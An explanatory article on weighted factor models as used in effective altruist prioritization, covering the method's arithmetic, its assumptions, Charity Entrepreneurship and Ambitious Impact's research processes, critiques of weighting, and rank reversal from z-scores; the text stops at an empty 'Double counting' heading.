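# Weighted factor models in effective altruist prioritization

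## What a weighted factor model is

A weighted factor model (WFM) is a table that ranks options by a weighted combination of their scores on several criteria. People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, build these tables when they have many options to compare and no single measurement is enough to decide between them. *Weighted factor models*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives two typical uses. One is choosing a country for a new programme, based on the scale of the problem there, the infrastructure and the absence of other charities. The other is choosing a career, based on salary, likely impact and room to grow. Ambitious Impact (AIM), formerly Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), an organisation that researches charity ideas and launches charities to carry them out, teaches the method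 to researchers and says it can also be used to compare grant proposals and job candidates.

An *option* is one of the things the table compares, such as a charity idea, a country or a job. A *criterion* is a feature on which every option gets a score, such as strength of evidence. The *score* is the number an option gets on one criterion, whether somebody measured it or judged it. The *weight* is the number that sets how much a criterion counts in the total. To find an option's total, multiply each of its scores by the weight of that criterion and add the results:

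total = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here s₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria. Because the weights sum to one, the total is a weighted arithmetic mean and stays on the same scale as the scores, such as 0 to 10. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, and dividing the total by the sum of the new weights returns it to the original scale.

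### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has time to investigate only one of three charity ideas in depth. She scores each from 0 to 10 on cost-effectiveness, strength of evidence, and how easily a small new charity could carry it out. She gives cost-effectiveness 50% of the weight, evidence 30% and ease 20%.

| Option | Cost-effectiveness (50%) | Evidence (30%) | Ease of execution (20%) | Total |
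|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Idea B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Idea C | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |

For idea B the sum is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.4 = 6.8. This is the highest total, although B ranks second on every factor. Idea A has the best cost-effectiveness, and idea C has the best evidence and the easiest execution, but each scores below B on everything else.

The differences between the totals are meaningful, so we can say that C is closer to A than to B. The ratios are not, because nothing in the method fixes where zero lies. B's total of 6.8 is about 6% higher than A's 6.4, but if the researcher had scored everything from 10 to 20 instead, the totals would have been 16.8 and 16.4, a difference of about 2% between the same two ideas. The option with the highest total may also not be worth pursuing. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials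 from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government, warns that the best option in such a table may still do more harm than good.

A total also reflects only the criteria that somebody thought to include. The manual's worked example is a family choosing among seven toasters on six criteria, with 30% of the weight on price, 25% on an adjustable slot and the rest on four less important criteria. A Tefal came first with 70 points out of 100 and a Kenwood second with 61. The family bought the Kenwood because, when they went to look at the two machines, they found that the Tefal was too long for a small kitchen, which none of the six criteria covered.

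The scores in the charity example are all on a 0 to 10 scale, but raw data rarely are. Ambitious Impact gives the example of an imaginary researcher choosing a holiday novel by its Goodreads rating, their appetite for it from 1 to 5, its reading time in minutes and its weight in grams. Adding minutes to grams is meaningless, so the figures first need *normalisation*, which means rescaling the scores on different criteria so that they can be combined. A higher score must also be better on every criterion, so a heavier book has to score lower. With 40% of the total based on appetite, 30% on Goodreads rating and 15% each on reading time and weight, Zadie Smith's *White Teeth* narrowly beats Iain Reid's *Foe*, even though the researcher was keener to read *Foe*.

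### What the sum assumes

Anyone who adds up weighted scores accepts a fixed rate of exchange between the criteria. In the charity table, a point of cost-effectiveness adds 0.5 to the total, a point of evidence 0.3 and a point of ease 0.2, so one point of cost-effectiveness is worth as much as 1⅔ points of evidence or 2½ points of ease. Idea A, which trails B by 0.4, could tie with it by gaining 0.8 points on cost-effectiveness, 1⅓ on evidence or 2 on ease. Under the formula, these three improvements are equally good.

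The rate is the same across the whole scale, so going from no evidence to a little is worth as much as going from very good evidence to excellent. Decision analysts call such methods *compensatory*, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, however low. A fourth idea with 10 for cost-effectiveness, 0 for evidence and 10 for ease would total 7.0 and beat all three ideas in the table. Whether that result is absurd depends on what the zero means. If nobody has studied the idea yet, a researcher might reasonably put it at the top of a list for further investigation. If good trials found no effect, the idea should not be on the list, however easy it is.

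The fixed rate applies to points, though, not to what the points measure. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, shows how to account for diminishing returns when assigning scores. Its example is a crisis response service scored partly on how many calls it can handle. Going from 80 to 100 calls an hour earns 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 earns only about 10. At least within a single criterion, then, diminishing returns are an objection to careless scoring rather than to the weighted sum itself.

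A harder condition is that the value of a point on one criterion must not depend on the option's other scores. This is called *mutual preferential independence*. Under the Government Analysis Function's strict definition, the trade-off between any two criteria must stay the same whatever the performance on a third. In the charity table, a researcher who would give up 1⅔ points of evidence for one point of cost-effectiveness must be willing to do so whether execution is easy or nearly impossible.

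The Department for Communities and Local Government points out that a person's enjoyment of a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge as well as the amount of each, so a weighted sum of the ingredients will not generally rank trifles as the eater would. Sometimes the dependence goes in only one direction. For example, most diners can choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine depends on the dish.

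This is a condition on preferences, and it is easy to confuse with correlation. Cars with nicer interiors tend to cost more, yet most buyers want a nicer interior and a lower price, and can judge either without knowing the other. Checking whether criteria are correlated therefore doesn't show whether they meet the condition. The practical sign of failure is that people asked to score or weigh a criterion keep answering "it depends". The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take this reluctance seriously and reconsider the choice of criteria.

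When charity ideas are scored, the value of one criterion can depend on another. Ease of execution is worth a lot if the programme works and next to nothing if it does not, since a charity gains little by delivering a useless programme smoothly. The Department for Communities and Local Government offers two simple fixes in its manual. The analyst can merge the criteria that depend on each other into one, or can set a minimum score for each and reject any idea that falls below it, in the hope that scores above the minimum can be added. A minimum of 5 for evidence would rule out idea A before any scores were added. Where neither fix works, the Department turns to more complex formulas, which usually involve some multiplication.

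### Where the method comes from

The WFM, which effective altruists did not invent, belongs to *multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA), a family of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict. In MCDA it is also called the weighted sum model, the linear additive model or the decision matrix. The Department for Communities and Local Government traces the theory to work in the 1940s and 1950s by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage on how a consistent person would choose under uncertainty. That work gave little direct help with practical decisions, such as an official's choice between five possible sites for a waste dump based on a dozen considerations.

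The manual credits the practical breakthrough to the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. An Austrian research institute circulated their manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), and it was published as the book *Decisions with multiple objectives* (1976). Keeney and Raiffa start with a table of options and criteria, test whether the criteria are independent, and estimate a function that turns each option's row into a single number. The weighted sum is the simplest such function. The general form of their model also accounts for uncertainty about each option's outcomes and allows criteria to interact.

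A WFM leaves out both of these features, which is why it fits in a spreadsheet. Uncertainty is often added back as a column headed "evidence", which then trades off against the other columns at a fixed rate. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests a subtler version, a "confidence" criterion defined as the probability that the option will deliver its other benefits, with a penalty that grows disproportionately as the probability falls. A plain score from 0 to 10 doesn't include this growing penalty unless the person scoring builds it in.

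### Lists, descriptive tables and cost-effectiveness analyses

A list of pros and cons is the simplest method related to a WFM. In a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin explained that hard decisions are hard chiefly because the reasons on both sides do not come to mind at the same time, and he advised listing them in two columns on half a sheet of paper. A WFM also lets people see the reasons together. But an ordinary list deals with one option at a time, and lists for different options may not cover the same considerations. Someone comparing three jobs may write down the salary of the first, the commute of the second and the pleasant colleagues at the third. A WFM requires a score for every option on every criterion, so a missing score shows up as an empty cell. Its weights also stop many trivial points from outweighing a single serious one.

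A more similar tool is a table with the same rows and columns as a WFM but with descriptions in the cells and no weights or totals. Consumer magazines publish their test results in this format, which suits readers with different priorities. Ambitious Impact uses such a table to compare its fully researched charity ideas. It recommends the table over a WFM when the decision is important and the table is the only tool in use, when there are perhaps 15 options rather than 100, or when reducing the information to one number would lose something valuable.

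Without weights, however, a table rarely produces a ranking. It can show that one option *dominates* another, meaning it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. None of the three charity ideas dominates another, so the scores alone are not enough to rank them. Readers tend to add up the scores in their heads, and so give every criterion equal weight without deciding to. The Department for Communities and Local Government therefore advises against putting scores from 0 to 100 in a table that nobody intends to weight.

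A *cost-effectiveness analysis* (CEA) estimates the good done per unit of money from quantities in real units, such as the number of people reached, the size of the effect on each and the cost of delivery. In global health, the result is often given in dollars per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Ambitious Impact cites one such estimate, based on a randomised trial, of $83 per DALY averted for women's groups that work on problems of pregnancy and newborn care.

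That figure is a claim about the world, and better data could show it to be wrong. Such figures can also be compared as ratios, which WFM totals cannot. If both estimates are right, a programme at $83 per DALY does twice as much good per dollar as one at $166. A WFM total of 6.8 has no unit, and no later measurement could refute it, although new facts might change the scores that went into it. However, the WFM can include factors that an analyst may find hard to express in dollars or DALYs, such as the difficulty of hiring a good founder or the risk that a government withdraws its permission.

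The two methods are often combined in one table, because the result of a CEA can be one of the criteria in a WFM, as in the first column of the charity example. British official guidance has not been consistent about whether to include cost as a criterion. In the 2009 manual's toaster example, the family treated price as a criterion like any other, while the Government Analysis Function insists on keeping costs out of the weighted sum and comparing them with the total benefit afterwards. It also reports that, under government policy, officials making public spending decisions may use MCDA to cut down a long list of options, but must assess the shortlist with a CEA or a cost-benefit analysis, which values benefits as well as costs in money.

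## How Charity Entrepreneurship and others use the method

In the research year before 2019/2020, a WFM was CE's main tool for comparing charity ideas. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas*, CE's table for assessing animal charities that year included cost-effectiveness and expert opinion as criteria. In 2019/2020 the WFM became one of four methods, alongside CEA, expert interviews, and "informed consideration", which is research with no preset procedure. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, CE made the change because it hoped each method would make up for weaknesses in the others, and because it wanted to learn which one best predicted the conclusions it reached by using all four.

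### The 2019/2020 process

CE's researchers filled in a prebuilt table with four main criteria, each of which had a key question and a long list of narrower ones:

| Criterion | Key question | One of the narrower questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the idea | How promising does the idea look, given its theory of change, evidence and rough cost-effectiveness? | Does the case rely heavily on one piece of evidence? |
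| Limiting factors | What would stop the charity from growing, and at what size? | Do weak projects in similar fields get funding? |
| Execution difficulty | How hard is it to set up and run the charity well, compared with the other ideas? | Would a subtly wrong decision by staff ruin its cost-effectiveness? |
| Externalities | What other good or bad effects would the charity have? | Could it put people off the whole cause? |

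A theory of change explains step by step how a charity's work should lead to the results it wants. Researchers worked through the table at three levels of detail. In the five-minute version, they gave each of the four criteria an intuitive score and added up the scores. In the two-hour version, they used the narrower questions as a guide and looked into the most important one in each group. In the twenty-hour version, they answered every question, if only tentatively, and revised their ratings as evidence came in.

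Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* shows where each version fitted into the research process. CE planned to start with about 300 ideas in each of four areas (mental health, animal welfare, health and development policy, and family planning) and end with one to four recommended charities in each.

| Stage | Ideas per area | Time per idea | Time on the WFM |
|---|---|---|---|
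| First sort | 300 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Second sort | 30 | 2 hours | 2 hours for animal ideas, none for the others |
| Full report | 10 | 80 hours | 20 hours |

In the first sort, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) assessed every idea with all four methods. Its *Idea Sort Report* explains that CE converted each method's scores into percentiles and averaged the four percentiles for each idea. In the second sort, CE used a different method for each area. It chose the WFM for animals because experts disagreed and there was little hard data for a CEA. It also wanted to compare the new ideas with the animal charities it had recommended the year before. For a full report, researchers spent 16 hours on the WFM before they interviewed experts or built a CEA, and another four hours afterwards.

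By these figures, CE planned to spend 960 of the three stages' 3,840 hours on the WFM, a quarter of the total, and the same on each of the other three methods. But it expected the WFM to account for between a quarter and a half of the final judgement, depending on the idea and the area. So it gave the WFM at least as much weight as the average method, and the most weight where many factors mattered and hard data were scarce.

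Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) trusted the method less in health policy. Its *Health and Development Policy* (2020) reports that the first sort cut 256 ideas to 31. Those 31 included lead paint regulation, universal salt iodisation, research into cluster headaches, and gender quotas for political positions. CE thought that policy ideas were too complex and too different from one another for a rigid set of questions, so it used informed consideration for the two-hour stage instead. Seven of the 31 went on to full reports, according to CE's *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020* (2020). Across all four areas, CE recommended eight ideas that year (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2020).

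### CE's case for the method, and the flaws it admits

CE's main argument for the WFM is that researchers ask the same questions about every idea and spend the same time on each. In a CEA, an important factor can be missing for one idea without anyone noticing, whereas a WFM has the same cells for every idea. CE concludes that gaps are less likely to affect one idea and not another. This is only partly right, because a factor left out for every option may still matter for just one, as length did for the Tefal toaster.

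CE also decided in advance how different answers would score. It expected this to help researchers with different intuitions reach the same conclusion more often than the other methods would. That is plausible, but CE gives no figures on how often its researchers agreed. Agreement also wouldn't show that they were right, since everyone who uses a badly designed table will repeat its mistakes.

A third advantage is that the reasons for a result are easy to see. CE coloured weak scores red and strong ones green to show why one idea ranked above another. The table can also combine hard figures, such as the number of people affected by measles, with judgements, such as how feasible it is to found a charity in India. CE also argues that a WFM limits the influence of any one factor and sometimes gives a high ranking to an idea that nobody would have picked by intuition.

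CE ranks the fact that few others use WFMs in the same formal way as the method's most important flaw. It says there might be a good reason for this that it doesn't know about. CE seems to have worried too much about this, given the decades of textbooks and official manuals on MCDA.

Inflexibility, second on CE's list, is a more serious problem. With preset weights, a factor that matters for most ideas gets a large weight even for an idea where it hardly matters. Researchers also spend hours on irrelevant questions and may miss an issue specific to one idea. These problems arise because researchers answer the same questions about every idea, a feature CE praises, and so can't adapt the table to each one.

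CE had to design most of the method before any research began, so the research year started with a long period without results, and feedback on the design came slowly. CE also admits that putting scores on judgements can make the table look more objective than it is. Each main score combines the answers to many questions, so a reader may struggle to find out which answers most affected it. This weakens the claim that the reasons are easy to see. A reader can see, for example, that an idea did badly on limiting factors, but may not be able to tell whether the problem was funding, staff or competition from other charities.

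### Whether the scores predicted anything

CE planned to test its methods by correlating each method's early scores with its eventual recommendations. This could have shown, for example, that a five-minute CEA predicted the recommendations far better than five minutes of expert opinion. CE doesn't appear to have published the results. There also seems to be no published comparison between WFM scores and how well the charities later did.

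The closest thing to a track record for WFMs is a remark in the Charity Entrepreneurship report about earlier years. About half of CE's top charities came from ideas that had looked very strong in the first hour of research, while the other half surprised the researchers to some extent. The remark is about quick judgements in general, so it provides little evidence about WFMs in particular.

The planned correlations would have been weak evidence in any case. If a WFM accounts for up to half of the final judgement, its scores will tend to correlate with that judgement whether or not they are any good. CE also never wrote full reports on the ideas it dropped after 20 minutes, so it couldn't learn how many of them deserved a recommendation. A better test would be to write full reports on a few low-scoring ideas picked at random, or to wait some years and compare the scores with the charities'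 results.

### Ranking countries

CE soon relied less on the WFM to choose ideas. Its *Our Research Process 2021-2022* includes only one WFM, which researchers built late in the process to compare countries, when five to ten ideas were left. *Our Research Process 2023-2024* adds a table about "paths to failure". Team members separately scored each idea on factors that might stop it from becoming a successful charity, spending 15 minutes on each idea. They assessed the evidence and modelled cost-effectiveness in separate steps, so the WFM mainly covered practical risks that are hard to include in a cost-effectiveness analysis.

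Country rankings are one of the main uses of WFMs at Ambitious Impact (AIM) today. They show whether an idea has enough promising locations and give the founders of a new charity a head start. AIM's training guide explains the steps using a charity that would campaign for legal limits on sodium in food.

The researcher first writes down the goal, here a list of the ten or twenty countries that would suit the charity best. The options are all the world's countries. AIM compares countries because most data are reported by country, but it warns that they are awkward units. A charity could work in India for decades without covering the whole country, yet cover Lesotho in a few years. National averages can also hide how the poorest people or rural areas are doing.

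AIM says that choosing the criteria is probably the hardest step, and recommends making a long list and cutting it down to those that are relevant, useful and practical. For the sodium charity, the relevant criteria include the burden of cardiovascular disease and how much salt people eat. Consumption of processed food was another candidate, but the data on salt were more detailed and closer to what the charity would try to change. To be useful, a criterion needs data for most countries and enough variation to separate them. If 90% of countries score 2 on a three-point scale, the criterion barely helps to distinguish them.

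Whether a column is practical depends mostly on how long it takes to compile. Morgan Fairless, the AIM researcher who built the sodium table, wanted a column for the number of relevant policies each country already had, and gave himself two hours to compile it from existing data. He was also unsure whether rich countries belonged on the list, so he added a switch that lets users include or exclude them.

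The researcher then collects the data, usually from international datasets, and normalises them with z-scores, sometimes taking logarithms first or capping extreme values. Where a country has no data, AIM enters a zero, which on this scale is the average of the countries. AIM says this takes the criterion out of consideration for that country. This is harmless if the country is about average, but a country with a severe salt problem that nobody has measured will rank too low.

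Finally, the researcher sets the weights and calculates the totals. Reviewers at AIM check whether the largest weights are on the factors that matter most for cost-effectiveness. AIM treats the ranking as a starting point for further research, including conversations with people who know the countries.

A WFM works better for comparing countries than for comparing charity ideas. The same statistics exist for most countries, and every country is a candidate for the same programme, so a question that matters for one usually matters for the rest. A mistake also does less harm, because the founders will look into the top countries themselves before they choose one.

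### The final choice among ideas

AIM makes its final choice with a descriptive table instead of a WFM. For a recent decision about large global health programmes, the columns covered the scale a charity could reach, the result of the CEA and how speculative it was. They also covered the quality of the evidence, the likelihood of success, experts' views, limiting factors, difficulty of execution, externalities and remaining uncertainties. Many of these factors were already in the 2019/2020 WFM, but AIM no longer adds them up.

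Only a few ideas are left by then, so the decision-makers can read everything about each one and don't need a total score. Suppose a CEA gives an excellent result that depends on one doubtful assumption. In a WFM, the idea would get a high score in one column and a low score in another, and its total would be the same as for an idea with middling scores in both. In a descriptive table, the decision-makers can see the assumption itself and discuss whether they believe it.

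A weighted sum can't capture some of AIM's decision criteria. One criterion in the 2023–24 process is variety, so that the recommended charities are not all of one type. Variety is a property of a set of ideas, so a single idea can't be scored on it. Another criterion is that ideas be substantially better than a fixed benchmark, which in global health policy was five times the cost-effectiveness of the top charities rated by the evaluator GiveWell. A WFM total can't show whether an idea meets that standard.

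This makes it harder for outsiders to see how the decision-makers traded one consideration against another, and it brings back, at the last step, the discretion that CE had tried to limit with preset scoring. On its page about the research process, AIM says that it tries to judge all ideas by the same criteria and that an idea must meet a high standard. It adds that some ideas do notably better on some requirements than on others, and that the team then weighs the pros and cons.

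This approach may have changed since AIM wrote its training guide. Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026), in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*, announced that AIM had closed its research training programme and put the course content on a new public site, along with notes on prioritisation and cost-effectiveness. They don't mention any change in how AIM uses WFMs.

### Personal decisions and a case from AI safety

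Smaller decisions rarely justify a spreadsheet, but AIM's co-founder Joey Savoie thinks the structure of a WFM is useful even without one. In *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model* (2024), he argues that good decisions depend largely on the number of meaningfully different criteria (the columns) and options (the rows). In his example, most people deciding whether to attend a conference would consider only yes or no. With more effort, they might think of sending a colleague for part of the event and arranging calls with the most important guests before and after it, which could achieve most of the same value at a lower cost.

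Savoie suggests finding three different approaches to a problem and three solutions for each, then comparing the best three of the nine on at least nine pros and cons. He puts the chance that this finds the best possible option at about 66%, compared with 20% for a more typical way of deciding. Those figures are his guesses, but his advice to generate many options addresses a weakness of WFMs, which can only rank the options someone has listed.

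Alexandra Bos followed a fuller version of CE's process before founding Catalyze, a non-profit that helps the field of AI safety grow. Bos collected about 85 ideas from online posts, old notes, brainstorming and people with experience in the field, and used a WFM to cut them to ten. For a list of that length, Bos recommends spending one to four minutes per idea and using only a few criteria, because each one has to be rated for every idea. At that pace, the whole list would take between one and a half and six hours. Four people who knew both Bos and the field then looked at the top 30 and suggested changes to the ratings.

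The next two stages took far longer, between 85 and 120 hours of research. Bos spent four to six hours on each of the ten ideas, wrote a report on each, and discussed the list with experts for an hour or two. This reduced the ten to three. Another 15 to 20 hours on each of the three led to the final choice.

To choose among the ten, Bos built a more detailed WFM but gave some criteria no weight because they were too uncertain. Bos did not try to score impact in detail because an accurate number seemed unattainable. The written reports covered impact instead by examining the evidence for each idea and the most likely reasons it might fail.

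Leaving out impact, the most important consideration, would have been a mistake if Bos had simply picked the idea with the highest total. But Bos also read the reports alongside the table, which was manageable with ten ideas. A made-up impact score with a large weight could have decided the ranking while looking as reliable as the other columns. We can't tell from this case whether Catalyze was the best of the 85 ideas, because nobody tried the other 84.

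Career choices often involve the same mix of guesses about impact and more certain facts, such as salary. Effective Thesis's *Weighted Factor Models (WFM) for Careers* offers a template for scoring and ranking career options. It advises readers to ask afterwards whether the top option feels right and fits their long-term goals, and what experienced professionals think of it. If the top option feels wrong, the completed template may have left out a criterion the person cares about.

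## Weights, rescaling and double counting

Two researchers can agree on every score in a WFM and still disagree about which option is best if they weight the factors differently. In the table of three charity ideas, B came first when cost-effectiveness had 50% of the weight, evidence 30% and ease of execution 20%. With weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, A overtakes B by 7.0 to 6.5. With equal weights, C comes first with 7.3.

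Changing the weights changes the exchange rate between criteria. One point of cost-effectiveness is worth 1⅔ points of evidence under the original weights and 3½ under weights of 70/20/10. The weights are arbitrary if nobody can give a reason to prefer one rate to the other.

### Whether unlike things can be added

Elliot Temple, a critic of the method who draws on Karl Popper's philosophy, argues on the EA Forum that most decisions have no correct rate for converting one factor into another. Feet convert to metres because both measure length, but no fixed number of dollars equals a given amount of cuteness, so someone choosing a pet can't add its price to its cuteness. Temple thinks converting both into points of "goodness" only hides the problem, because doing so also sets a rate between price and cuteness. Someone who can't compare the two directly has no basis for those conversions.

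Temple grants that such conversions can work in narrow settings. Chess programs count a rook as five pawns and a knight as 3.25, and they beat the best human players. But chess has a clear objective and almost nothing outside the game matters, whereas the right exchange rate between money and free time depends on the rest of a person's life. Temple also suspects that people adjust weights until the result looks right, as when the compilers of college rankings give large weights to whatever Harvard does well.

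The usual reply is that the chooser adds the value to her of a lower price to the value to her of a cuter pet, rather than adding dollars to cuteness. If she pays $100 more for the cuter of two otherwise identical kittens, the difference is worth at least $100 to her. Health economists ask people to make such comparisons directly. If someone is indifferent between ten years in moderate pain and eight years in perfect health, the economists count a year in moderate pain as 0.8 of a healthy year. The answers are imprecise and vary between people, but they are not meaningless.

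This answers the claim that the addition is impossible, but not Temple's complaint that no one can learn from the sum what the rates should be, which is a serious one for charities. The value of a cute kitten is up to its owner, but a researcher can be wrong about the value of a point of evidence, because it depends partly on how much more often well-evidenced programmes succeed.

Temple suggests instead turning each criterion into a pass-or-fail test, rejecting any option that fails one, and ranking the rest on a single factor if necessary. This avoids setting exchange rates between criteria, but someone still has to choose the pass marks, and a minimum of 5 for evidence is as much a judgement as a weight of 30%. The method also treats an idea that barely passes on evidence as equal to one with excellent evidence.

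### Swing weighting

Many people set weights by asking how important each criterion is. Decision analysts prefer *swing weighting*, which bases each criterion's weight on the value of moving from the worst option to the best on that criterion. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) explains the steps. On every criterion, the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. The group then picks the criterion on which the swing from 0 to 100 matters most and gives it a weight of 100. If another criterion's swing matters half as much, its weight is 50. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights makes them add up to one.

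The guidance uses the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose. If they weighted safety by its importance, tiny differences in crash ratings would outweigh large differences in price.

Researchers can also use swing weighting to check existing weights. In the charity table, cost-effectiveness runs from 4 to 8, so the swing is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 points of the total. Evidence runs from 4 to 9, so its swing is worth 1.5 points, and the swing on ease is worth 0.6. The researcher can then ask whether going from the weakest evidence on her list to the strongest is worth three quarters as much as going from the worst cost-effectiveness to the best. That is easier to think about than whether evidence should have a weight of 30%.

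The UK government rejects simple scoring and weighting for policy appraisal because the method doesn't examine these trade-offs. (The advice refers to an edition of *The Green Book*, the government's appraisal manual, that was replaced by a new one in February 2026.) By contrast, Ambitious Impact tells its researchers to make each weight match the criterion's importance. Researchers who do this should at least ask which difference between the options that importance refers to.

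### Whether exact weights matter

Careful weighting would be a waste of time if the exact weights made little difference. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reported five comparisons between human predictions and weighted sums of the same information. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to predict whether 861 patients would be classed as psychotic or neurotic. In three others, people predicted graduate students' grades or their teachers' later ratings of them. In the last, people estimated values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on size, shape and shade.

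Dawes and a colleague put the variables on a common scale and gave each one the right sign, so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. They then tried random weights, equal weights, and weights fitted by regression. The table shows how closely the predictions from each set of weights correlated with the true outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new data |
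|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights did better than the average judge in every comparison, and better than regression in three of the four comparisons that included it. Regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 past cases per variable before its weights do better than equal ones, and nobody choosing between new charity ideas has that much data.

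Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which features to look at but bad at combining them into an overall judgment. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a weighted sum of the features the same doctors had recorded did. This supports the basic design of a WFM, in which people score each factor and a formula combines the scores.

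The finding about equal weights is harder to apply to charities. Different weights give similar results as long as the criteria are not negatively correlated. If two criteria are on a common scale and uncorrelated, a total that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that counts the second double. If the criteria have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the correlation between the totals drops to 0.50, and at −0.8 it drops to zero. The three charity ideas have this problem, because the most cost-effective one has the weakest evidence and the least cost-effective one has the strongest.

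Such trade-offs are probably common among finalists. An idea with weak evidence is unlikely to make the last ten unless something else about it is outstanding, so finalists tend to have different strengths. Equal weights are therefore safer for cutting 300 ideas to 30 than for choosing one of the last three. Dawes could also check predictions against actual grades and diagnoses, but apparently no one has tested WFM scores for charities in this way.

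More recent experiments add little. In *Successful everyday decision making*, Banks and Gamblin (2022) asked people online about a decision they were facing, such as what to have for dinner or whether to apply for a new job. Participants named two options and listed up to six attributes that might make them prefer one. They rated how good or bad each attribute was for each option, and how likely it was. The weighted rule multiplied each rating by the attribute's likelihood, and the equal-weights rule left likelihood out.

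In the first experiment, both rules correctly predicted 69.6% of choices. The weighted rule did slightly better in the second (67.8% to 65.2%) and slightly worse in the third (63.4% to 65.9%). Participants in the third experiment also rated their satisfaction with the outcome a week later. The weighted rule explained 8.4% of the variation in these ratings and the equal-weights rule 7.9%.

These weights were likelihoods, though, not judgements of how much each attribute mattered. Banks and Gamblin point out that most of the likelihoods were high, so multiplying by them made little difference. The participants also judged their own outcomes. People can usually tell whether they enjoyed their dinner, but a donor's satisfaction is not evidence that a charity helped anyone.

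### Z-scores

Even equal weights make no sense until the criteria are on comparable scales. AIM and Charity Entrepreneurship use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average of the options compared:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the option's value, m is the average across all the options, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are. AIM calculates the *sample* standard deviation by adding up the squared distances from the average, dividing the total by one less than the number of options, and taking the square root.

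Charity Entrepreneurship adopted z-scores partly to correct for uneven scoring. Suppose a researcher scores ideas from 1 to 10. Her scores for the scale of the problem vary widely, but her scores for tractability, or how easy it is to make progress, are nearly all 4 or 5. Scale will then have more influence on the ranking, even if she thinks tractability matters more. Z-scores give both criteria the same spread.

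That is an improvement if the narrow range comes from her scoring habits. But if the ideas really are about equally tractable, z-scores magnify trivial differences. Three cars with safety scores of 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 get z-scores of −1, 0 and 1, as if they had scored 1, 5 and 9. Swing weighting is meant to prevent this mistake. A weight on a z-scored criterion is the value of one standard deviation, so the researcher needs to know how many lives, dollars or points a standard deviation represents before she sets the weight.

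### How a new option can reverse the order of the others

The average and the standard deviation both depend on which options are on the list, so adding an option can distort the ranking of the others. A post on the EA Forum demonstrates this by adding a fictional charity to a list of three. The new charity asks mosquitoes to stop spreading malaria. It expects to save a life for every $10 but has no evidence that it can. Adding it moves the last of the original three charities to first place.

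In a simpler example, programmes P, R and Q have z-scores on two criteria, lives saved per $100,000 (weighted 60%) and evidence (weighted 40%). Programme S, which makes the same promise as the mosquito charity, then joins the list.

| Programme | Lives saved per $100,000 | Evidence (0–10) | Total without S | Total with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| R | 15 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
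| Q | 10 | 7 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| S | 10,000 | 0 | – | 0.32 |

Without S, the order is P, R, Q. Adding S changes the order of these three to Q, R, P, although nothing about them has changed. This is called *rank reversal*. S raises the standard deviation for lives saved from 5 to almost 5,000, so the gap between 10 and 20 lives becomes negligible and the order depends on evidence. The weights are still 60% and 40%, but the exchange rate for one point of evidence rises from 3⅓ to about 1,070 lives per $100,000.

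Ambitious Impact often limits the effect of extreme values by capping z-scores at −2 and 2, so that India and China don't come first in every country ranking just because of their large populations. The cap wouldn't help here, since S has a z-score of only 1.5 for lives saved. With the sample standard deviation, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, where n is the number of options. The maximum is 1.79 for five options and 2.04 for six, so a cap at 2 has no effect on a list of five or fewer. Even on a long list, capping z-scores after they are calculated reduces the outlier's lead but doesn't restore the differences between the other options.

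AIM also uses logarithms for quantities such as population that vary by several orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling counts the same, so going from 10 million people to 20 million adds as much to the score as going from 500 million to a billion. AIM thinks this suits a charity that delivers a service itself and may never cover all of India. For a charity that campaigns for national laws, it may be better to count population in direct proportion. In the example above, taking logarithms before calculating the z-scores still leaves the order at Q, R, P.

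Fixing the scale before looking at the options is more reliable. For example, the researcher could decide that 25 lives per $100,000 scores 10 and no lives scores 0. The order of P, R and Q then stays the same whichever options are added. S would still win if its score could go above 10, so she also needs to reject unsupported claims. If she prefers z-scores, she should reject those claims before calculating them.

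### Double counting

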